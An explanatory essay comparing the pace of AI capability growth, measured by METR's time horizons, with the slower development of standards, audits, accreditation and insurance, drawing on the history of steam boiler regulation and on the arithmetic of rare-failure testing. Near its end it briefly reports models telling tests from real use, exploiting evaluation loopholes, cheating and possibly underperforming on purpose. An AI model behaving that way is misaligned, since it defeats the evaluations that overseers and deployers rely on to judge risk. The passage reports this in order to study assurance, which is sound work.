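# AI progress and the slower pace of verification, accreditation and insurance

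## How verification, standards, accreditation and insurance work together

Assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system or organisation does what people claim it does. For most hazardous technologies, several institutions share this work. Laboratories test the product, committees write standards for it, assessors check the product against those standards, accreditation bodies examine the assessors, and insurers price the remaining risk. These arrangements took about half a century to build for steam boilers, the example used below. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve within months, and researchers, insurers and governments disagree about how much this difference in pace matters.

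When a hospital considers buying an AI system for reading chest scans, the company that built the system is the developer, and the hospital, which would use it on patients, is the deployer. Before signing, the hospital's managers will ask who has tested the system, what standard it was tested against, and who pays if it misses a tumour. No single institution can answer all these questions, and most depend on work that another must do first.

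### The links and what each one needs

The process usually starts with a test. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards organisations, defines testing as determining an object's characteristics according to a procedure. The procedure matters as much as the result. If the developer reports that its system finds nine in ten tumours, the hospital can make little of that figure without knowing whose scans were used and how doctors established which patients had cancer.

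A standard is an agreed document that states requirements or test methods. For the hospital's system, it might set the share of tumours a product must find and the number of false alarms it may raise. A committee can write such a requirement only once somebody knows how to measure performance, so standards for test methods often come before standards for performance.

Conformity assessment is the formal process of showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. It includes testing, inspection and audit. An auditor needs the requirements before starting, because without them the auditor can describe the hospital's system but cannot pass or fail it. Conformity assessment also includes verification, which means checking a specific claim against evidence. ISO/IEC use "verification" for claims about results already obtained and "validation" for claims about an intended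 future use. The hospital needs both, because last year's results may be true but still a poor indication of how well the system will work for next year's patients on a new scanner.

It also matters who does the assessing. A developer testing its own product is doing self-assessment, or first-party assessment. A hospital running the system on its own archive of old scans is doing second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the product. A third-party assessor is independent of the developer and has no such interest. An outside consultant who acts for the developer and under its control still counts as first party. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) recognises assurance by developers, deployers and third parties, but puts particular weight on third parties, partly for their independence and partly because many firms lack the skills to do the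 work themselves. However, an outside assessor knows the system less well than the developer does and must ask the developer for access.

Accreditation is official recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, grants it. An accreditation body examines the laboratory that tests a hospital's software, not the software itself, so "accredited" on a certificate refers to the laboratory that issued it. Accreditors need an agreed description of what a competent assessor does, which is hard to write while the tests and standards are still changing.

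An insurer agrees to pay certain losses in exchange for a premium. To set the premium, it needs records of how often losses happen and how large they are. It also needs to see how each customer behaves, because people may take less care once they are insured (moral hazard) and the riskiest customers are often the keenest to buy (adverse selection). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws a comparison with fire insurance, which nobody would sell without knowing whether wood burns more readily than brick.

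Liability law determines who must pay for harm, and this creates much of the demand for verification, standards, accreditation and insurance. If the law left the cost of a missed tumour with the patient, the hospital and the developer would have little financial reason to buy insurance or pay for an inspection. A certificate does not settle who must pay because, according to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee of its own.

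### Steam boilers in the United States

American steam boilers went through the whole sequence. In 1824, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, members of the House of Representatives discussed barring high-pressure engines from steamboats, but they had virtually no information about engines or boilers, and the resolution died. Congress passed steamboat laws in 1838 and 1852. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an econometric study of explosions, deaths and river traffic, attributes a dramatic initial fall in explosions to the 1852 law but none to the 1838 law. It also finds that travel had become steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, and that federal research into boilers may have helped more than federal rules.

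There was little law on land boilers to study. *Boiler Explosions*, a November 1869 article in Scientific American, said there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water, and described state supervision of them as almost nonexistent.

Insurers moved first, following an English model. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected boilers but did not cover losses, and in 1859 another company added an insurance policy to the inspection. In Connecticut, a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club took up the same idea, and the resulting company, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, opened in 1866. According to Munich Re, the reinsurance group that now owns the company, the reasoning was that insurance would give owners an incentive to accept inspection and would guarantee that the inspection was good.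 Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported that the company had 2,500 boilers in its care by April 1869.

The founders had almost no loss records on which to base their prices. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, Fitch's paper for the fiftieth anniversary of the trade in America, says they relied partly on the "meager experience" of the English companies and probably more on their own judgement. They charged between 1 and 1½ per cent of the sum insured each year. For a plant with two boilers, $4,000 of cover cost $40 a year at a steam pressure of 80 pounds per square inch, and up to $60 at higher pressures.

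The company then accumulated records of explosions. It counted 170 across the country in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. Scientific American published these figures the following March in *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Sawmills and other woodworking plants accounted for 47 of the explosions, more than any other class, so an underwriter could begin to tell dangerous customers from safe ones. By 1913, when a manual of rates replaced the old percentages, the average charge had dropped below 1 per cent.

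About half of premium income went on inspection. Inspectors' returns for 1915, which Fitch reproduced, list 178,992 defects, of which 22,077 were dangerous. Fitch credited inspection with a declining loss ratio, the insurer's measure of what explosions cost it. But Fitch was an insider, and the paper doesn't compare insured boilers with uninsured ones of the same kind. Insurance did not end the explosions. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade after 1880, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. The country had at most about 100,000 boilers in service at the time, so on average at least one in 500 exploded each year.

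Engineers' first standards covered measurement. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), founded in 1880, issued a code for conducting boiler trials in 1884, according to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*. An insurer then wrote rules for building boilers, known as the "Hartford Standards." Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates these rules to 1888 and their adoption by the boiler manufacturers' association to 1889.

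In March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The property loss was about $250,000, while insurers at the time considered $5,000 the proper average cover for one boiler. According to ASME, a five-person Board of Boiler Rules drafted a brief set of limits in 1906, which the Massachusetts legislature endorsed.

A national code took longer. ASME's president, who headed a boiler company, proposed it in 1911, and the committee that wrote it included boiler makers, a steel producer, two professors and an insurance engineer. Some manufacturers fought any limit on pressure, and one Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of spreading propaganda for state control of boiler design. The 114-page first edition appeared in spring 1915, and ASME began certifying against it the same year.

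States had their own boiler rules and marks of approval, and Brennan quotes a campaigner for uniform law who had seen a single boiler with 22 stamps. In December 1919 Ohio's chief boiler inspector and six colleagues founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to hold inspectors everywhere to the same qualifications. It issued its first commissions, or licences, in 1921.

The first national boiler code came 49 years after the first boiler insurer, and the first commissioned inspectors came six years after the code. The last parts of the system came much later. ASME has required accreditation of the agencies that inspect ordinary boilers only since 1997. National Board's *South Carolina's Boiler Law* recounts that the state had no boiler law until 2005, when the twentieth attempt to pass one succeeded.

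In Hartford the insurer came before the inspectors and the standard, although in principle an insurer needs an inspector and an inspector needs a standard. It hired its own inspectors, compiled its own loss records and eventually wrote its own standard. It could do this because boiler accidents were frequent enough to tally and mostly small and local, so early pricing mistakes did not ruin it. Boilers also changed slowly, with typical working pressure rising from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. Even so, Fitch conceded after fifty years that nobody could price the rare catastrophe, any more than they could forecast an earthquake, and recommended the best possible inspection instead.

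Private effort largely failed to reach railway locomotives, which mostly ran uninsured and exploded far too often. Fitch saw a noticeable fall in explosions only after a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, took control of locomotive design and inspection. Liability law also came late. As states passed liability and workers' compensation laws, an explosion that killed employees could bring much larger claims, so owners bought far larger policies.

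Fire and car safety have a similar history. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments still turn its model codes into law. Car insurers paid for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades. CSIS concedes that leaving public safety to firms that answer to no electorate is uncomfortable, but argues that legislation has often been impossible to pass or outdated by the time it passed. Its main example is cyber insurance.

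### Two ideas about lag

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge set out the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). One reason is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology gather around it and obstruct control. The boiler makers who resisted pressure limits in 1914 are a good example.

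Collingridge proposed ways to control technology despite his dilemma, including keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can later reverse. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but neglect these remedies. Decisions to use boilers were relatively easy to reverse, since an inspector could condemn one boiler without shutting down the rest.

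Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described the "pacing problem" to ASU News as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argued that technology was accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others escape meaningful oversight. One of his examples is American air-quality law. Congress tied legal deadlines to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for changes to it, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep the standard up to date.

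Technology Liberation Front's *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem. The boiler record suggests that the two problems are different. In 1824 Congress needed more knowledge, which acting faster would not have provided. By 1869 it was common knowledge that land boilers exploded, but the country lacked a standard and qualified people to apply it, so building institutions faster would have helped.

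In the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Andrew Askland argues that lawyers and officials who wait until a product nears the public have more to learn in less time, and that by then other systems may depend on the technology so heavily that changing it is difficult or impossible. He is answering the view that law can leave most research alone until that point and judge the product then. There is a respectable case for that view, and the strength of his answer depends on how quickly people come to rely on the technology and how long the institutions need to catch up.

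## How fast AI capabilities grow and how long assurance takes

The typical working pressure of American boilers doubled less than one and a half times in forty years. AI models change much faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, estimates that the length of software task the best models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months. Committees, auditors and insurers mostly work on timescales of years. Comparing these speeds takes some care, because METR's figure is a narrow measure and people take time to put new capabilities to use.

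### How METR measures capability

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, give little idea of what a model can do in the real world.

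The measurement starts with people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, meaning a model with tools that can work through many steps, and runs the agent six times on each. Finally it fits a curve that links the length of a task to the agent's chance of success. In simplified form the curve is

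*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

The 50 per cent horizon is of little use to an assessor, because nobody would certify a medical device that worked half the time. As an illustration, if β is 1 and the 50 per cent horizon is 27 hours, the curve gives an 80 per cent chance of success on tasks of six and three-quarter hours, and a 99 per cent chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR publishes 80 per cent horizons, but estimating a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the estimate.

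A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean the model works alone for 27 hours, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do, because someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on 5 of them and estimated the length of the other 26, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported results on newer, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

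METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar pattern in its own data. The three measures on which it saw progress speed up mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones.

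The doubling time depends on the period measured. It was about seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 METR put it at 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023, and at 89 days (2.9 months) for models released since 2024. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if the most skilled people attempted the hardest tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

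Even specialists find the trend hard to forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66. By March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). November's 27 hours is close to her January forecast after all, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

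### How long the institutions take

ISO, the international standards organisation, says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. A European standard takes about six years on average, and in October 2026 the European Commission proposed cutting that to four.

The EU's Digital Services Act shows how long a new audit requirement can take to produce its first reports. The act requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. It became law in October 2022, and the first audit reports came out 25 months later, in November 2024. The Commission had proposed the law in December 2020, 47 months before those reports.

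It is harder to measure how long insurance takes to develop, because a company can sell a policy long before anyone knows what it should cost. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to become an established line of business. Boiler insurers did not have a manual of rates until 47 years after the first American company was founded.

The last column of the table divides each of these durations by METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months. This assumes that the doubling time stays constant.

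| Process | Time | Doublings at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one model's time horizon (METR) | At least 1–2 weeks | About 0.1 |
| One doubling of the time horizon (Kinniment and colleagues) | 3.6 months | 1 |
| New audit duty, from law to first reports (Digital Services Act) | 25 months | 7 |
| International standard (ISO) | About 3 years | 10 |
| First European AI standard, from request to publication | 41 months | 11 |
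| European standard, as the Commission proposes | 4 years | 13 |
| European standard, current average | About 6 years | 20 |
| New line of insurance (cyber) | About 20 years | 67 |

The six-year row gives an absurd result if taken literally. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 72 months contain 20 doublings, which multiply the starting figure by 1,048,576. A horizon of 27 hours would become 28 million hours, or about 14,000 years of work for one person. That work would also have to be a single task, because METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Nobody could time a person on such a task, so the measure would become unusable long before the six years were up. The trend therefore cannot simply be extended over the life of a standards project. The calculation is no evidence that the trend will hold, and a standards committee could not plan around the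 result.

### One finished case

A completed project makes a better comparison because its start and end dates are both known. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies for AI standards in May 2023. The first standard was published 41 months later, in October 2026, which was 18 months after the original deadline of April 2025.

When the request went out, the most capable public model was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. METR later put the March version's horizon at 3.5 minutes. November's figure is 27 hours, or 1,620 minutes, which is about 463 times as long. That is nearly nine doublings, or one every 4.6 months.

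That is slower than the current rate of doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate from the start, the horizon would have reached about 156 hours, almost six times the actual figure. Actual growth was still much faster than the older trend of doubling every seven months, which would have produced a horizon of less than three and a half hours.

The two measurements come from different tasks, however. METR tested GPT-4 on the 228 tasks it was using in January 2026, and the newest models on the longer, harder set. Changing the tasks can alter the result a good deal. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as GPT-4's on METR's first set and 61 times as long on the second. GPT-4's own horizon is uncertain, with a range of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, and this alone puts the growth anywhere from about 235-fold to about 1,000-fold. METR published the 27-hour figure on 20 November, so it may slightly overstate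 what models could do in October. It is safer to describe the growth as between eight and ten doublings than as 463-fold.

Some of those doublings were also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the European case, about three of the nine doublings fell within the easy range. The other six, which took the horizon from half an hour to 27 hours, are the ones that would trouble a committee deciding what a test should contain.

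### What the comparison leaves out

A time horizon does not measure risk. Choosing the wrong dose of a drug takes a few seconds, while a 27-hour programming task may be harmless. A longer horizon raises risk mainly when it leads people to leave an agent unsupervised for longer, so that mistakes accumulate before anyone checks. The software horizon also applies only to a narrow kind of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a hospital can't use the software figure to judge a system that reads chest scans.

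Agents also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the October figure was 46 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents therefore probably succeeded half the time on tasks of a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves a model to users.

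*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) emphasises this gap. Naam extended METR's trend using a separate capability index and got 26.7 hours for September 2026 at 80 per cent success. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is Naam's own reconstruction, and its closeness to METR's 27 is a coincidence, since METR's figure is for 50 per cent success. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also supports the general point. It reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

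Naam also argues that AI is improving at real work much more slowly than the forecasts imply, though the evidence on this is less one-sided. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13 per cent of the four-to-eight-hour ones. By October they completed 35 per cent of the longer tasks, a higher share than they had managed in March on tasks half as long. That suggests at least one doubling in task length in seven months, which is slower than METR's rate but still much faster than any committee in the table.

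Some standards go out of date faster than others. A standard on management processes might require a developer to keep records, name a responsible person and investigate incidents. Those requirements still make sense when the model is replaced, even after nine doublings. A test with fixed tasks goes out of date much sooner. METR published its first set in March 2025, revised it the following January and needed harder tasks by November 2026. The last column of the table therefore overstates the problem for management standards. But a well-run company can still sell a poor product, and the hospital's managers would learn nothing from such a standard about how many tumours the system misses.

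### The argument that the lag limits itself

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton when they wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think comparisons of this kind should use the speed of adoption rather than the speed of capability growth. They argue that invention, product development and adoption are separate processes, and that adoption moves only as fast as people and organisations can change. A company can release a stronger model overnight, but a hospital has to buy it, fit it into its routines, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

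Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill, because developers can't foresee in testing all the conditions a system will meet. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis sold by Epic, an American maker of hospital software. It seemed accurate in the company's own checks, but when outside researchers tried it on a hospital's records, it missed two-thirds of the cases. Experiences like this make buyers cautious and give regulators a reason to demand evidence. If this account is right, a lack of assurance slows adoption. A hospital that can't get evidence it trusts won't buy the tool, so the gap between what models can do and what anyone has verified would harm few patients. Hurrying the institutions that provide assurance might then achieve little except weaker checks.

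On this view, AI use in 2026 should be concentrated where it doesn't need approval. Data on agents fit this prediction fairly well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that software engineering made up nearly half of the agent activity on its public API. Agents had begun to appear in health care, finance and cybersecurity, but not yet at scale, and most of their actions were low-risk and reversible.

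However, agents might be rare in hospitals because they are not yet good enough at hospital work, rather than because regulators and careful buyers keep them out. Models are strongest at software, where a computer can check the answers, but few people in that field need a licence, so either reason could explain the pattern. If capability matters more, adoption in hospitals will become easier as models improve. Data from one company's customers is not enough to tell which reason matters more.

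Surveys of chatbot use fit the argument less well. Gallup's survey of American workers at the end of 2025 found that AI use was most common in technology, followed by finance, and least common in retail, even though finance is among the most heavily regulated industries and retail is not. This is probably because regulators approve particular products and decisions, and much office work falls outside their approvals. A bank may need to validate a model that decides who gets a loan, while an employee who uses a chatbot to summarise the applicant's file may need only a manager's permission. Similarly, the hospital's scan reader has to pass a formal approval, but a general chatbot that drafts letters to patients often does not. Narayanan and Kapoor's brake therefore acts on regulated uses, which cover only part of the work in a regulated industry.

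Missing assurance has the least effect inside the AI companies, where it does nothing to slow the automation of research. No outside body has to approve an agent before OpenAI or Anthropic uses it for research, and both use agents heavily. Newsroom America reported that a METR study in November 2026 found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Kapoor welcomed METR's new judgement tasks and was not surprised that models did badly on them, which is consistent with the view that research as a whole will be slow to automate. But even partial automation of research makes the next models arrive sooner.

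## Why testing falls behind the systems tested

Faster releases leave assessors less time to test each model, but testing would be slow even without them. Before a hospital can rely on a test result, an assessor has to define what the system is for, choose something to measure and run enough trials. The assessor must then show that the result holds for real patients and that it still holds after the system changes. These steps are manageable for an AI system that only reads scans. Each step is harder for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task.

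### Defining the use and choosing a measure

The scan reader marks suspected tumours on chest scans of adults, taken on named scanners, and a radiologist reviews every scan. From this description, an assessor knows which scans belong in the test. Nobody can describe the use of the hospital's general chatbot this precisely. Staff may start by drafting letters with it, then summarise records, then ask about drug doses, and the developer may have tested none of these.

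Testing an AI system on a few uses reveals little about how it will perform on others. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), chaired by Yoshua Bengio and guided by more than 100 experts, calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged". These systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Examiners can usually assume that a person who passes a hard exam would also pass an easy one, but they cannot assume this of an AI model.

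The model is also only part of what the hospital uses. The harm a chatbot can do depends on which records it can open and who reads its output before a patient does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction errors" for the wrong conclusions an assessor draws by testing one component alone and treating the result as applying to the whole system.

Next, the assessor needs a measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, so a score can rank two models without showing how much better one of them is. For example, Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A certificate also needs a known link between the score and harm. If a chatbot's score on medical exam questions rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the hospital still can't tell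 how many patients the chatbot's mistakes would injure. People also use measures to support claims they were never designed to test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and business people sharing METR's chart of software tasks as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

Comparing models with people gives a score more meaning, but the result depends on which human attempts and which tasks are included. When ErnestScribbler counted failed human attempts at METR's tasks as well as successful ones, the models' time horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent. METR's January 2026 revision of its task set raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and cut one for GPT-4 by 57 per cent. Errors of this size do little harm to a trend that spans several doublings, but they would matter a great deal if a regulator set a pass mark, because a model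 could pass on one set of tasks and fail on the other.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when models get nearly everything right. To find the limit of a model's ability, an assessor needs tasks that the model fails, and a saturated test has few left. Most tasks in METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Cotra blamed near-saturation for the very wide interval around METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. With so few failures, METR could rule out a short horizon but could hardly set an upper limit. By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

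Harder tasks fix this for a while, but each new set takes more work to produce. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, called for tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days. If METR wrote 30 tasks of 40 hours each and paid three professionals to attempt every one, the attempts would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person, and some would fail. A later model might saturate the new set within months.

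Human performance is also a limited yardstick, because once a model outperforms the people in the comparison group, the comparison shows only that the model is ahead. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Work that calls for judgement is further from saturation but harder to score. METR's researchers had to grade the AI-designed evaluations themselves, and they rated newer models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from grades like these, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. METR's precise measurements of progress are therefore mostly limited to tasks with checkable answers, while much of what a hospital or bank wants from AI involves judgement.

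### How many trials a rare failure requires

Once the hospital and the assessor have agreed on a use and a measure, testing will soon reveal frequent failures but may miss rare ones. The assessor therefore needs to know how many consecutive trials without a failure would count as good evidence.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the assessor needs a run so long that a system failing at rate *p* would get through it only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

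*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small values of *p* this is very close to 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

These are minimum figures. If one failure occurs, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995. Even a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of that limit, has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

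The length of a test depends on how long each trial takes to check. Suppose the hospital wants fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the chatbot's letters to contain a dangerous drug dose. To show this, the assessor must generate about 30,000 letters and have a pharmacist read them all. At one minute a letter, the reading takes 500 hours, or twelve and a half working weeks. Even then, the sample is large enough only if the pharmacist makes no mistakes and finds no dangerous dose.

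Self-driving cars are the best-known application of this arithmetic. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, takes as its baseline the American fatality rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

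Real fleets have fatal crashes, which increases the mileage needed. Estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, demonstrating it with 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. If they were only 5 per cent safer, it would take 215 billion miles. Human driving also changes during the test. The American rate in 1994 was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet that still only matched that rate in 2013 would have been well behind human drivers.

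Less serious failures are much easier to measure because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the hundred cars could show they match the human rate of reported injuries after two months and 3.9 million failure-free miles, and the rate of reported crashes after one month and 1.6 million. A developer might therefore want to use crashes as a substitute for deaths, but this works only if crashes are as likely to be fatal when software drives as when a person does, and self-driving cars may crash in different ways.

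The formula also requires each trial to be an independent, random draw from the situations the system will meet in use. Miles on public roads come fairly close to this, but AI tests seldom do, because people write test questions in batches and run the same question several times. METR's roughly 230 tasks come from only about 80 families of related tasks, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Running each task six times gives nearly 1,400 runs, but a model that fails one task in a family will probably fail the others too.

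The standard correction for such groups is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between trials within a group. If an assessor runs 3,000 trials in groups of ten and ρ is 0.5, the trials carry about as much information as 545 independent ones. With no failures, the assessor can then rule out failure rates above about 1 in 180, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent trials would allow. If trials in the same group always give the same result, the 3,000 trials carry only as much information as 300 independent ones. Running more copies of the model doesn't help, because every copy has the same weaknesses.

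Random draws are the wrong model for requests from someone who is looking for a failure. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 on ordinary requests offers little protection against a person who keeps trying until something works.

### From the test to real use

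The same publication describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Naam's rough comparison with company data suggests that the gap is large, and even a much smaller one would matter to a hospital that had relied on benchmark results. For the same models at 80 per cent success, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times Google's.

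Tests can also understate what a model will do, because results depend on the instructions and tools it is given. The post about a bigger benchmark argues that much of the practical improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from the software around the models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which METR did not test. An assessor who tests a model with simple tools may therefore miss abilities that appear when a deployer gives it better tools.

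It is especially hard to show that a model can't do something dangerous. A failed attempt may mean only that the assessor used the wrong prompt, and no assessor can try every prompt. In 2025 several developers could not rule out, from their pre-release tests, that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards.

AI models can also respond to the test itself, a difficulty with no real equivalent in boilers or cars. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that exploits a loophole gets credit for a task it has not done, while tests may miss an ability or a fault in a model that behaves differently under test. Running more trials doesn't solve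 either problem. If a model behaves well only when its input looks like a test, 30,000 clean trials establish only its failure rate in tests.

Assessors have some ways to look for this. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. METR's confidence that the results were not misleading depended partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. Outside assessors often depend on the developer in this way, and the public sees less than they do. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

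### What an update does to the evidence

All of these calculations treat the system as fixed. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list exchange about the RAND study in which Lorenzo Strigini points out that the inference assumes neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes. If a company updates its driving software after 200 million clean miles, those miles count as evidence about the new version only if somebody can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

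With conventional software, engineers can sometimes trace which functions a changed line affects and so show that an earlier test result still applies. Further training changes many of an AI model's internal numbers at once, and researchers still understand the inner workings of these models poorly, so the assessor must usually either repeat the test or assume that the old result still applies. Repeating a small part of the test would reveal whether the model had become much worse, but confirming that its failure rate was still 1 in 10,000 would take as many trials as the original test.

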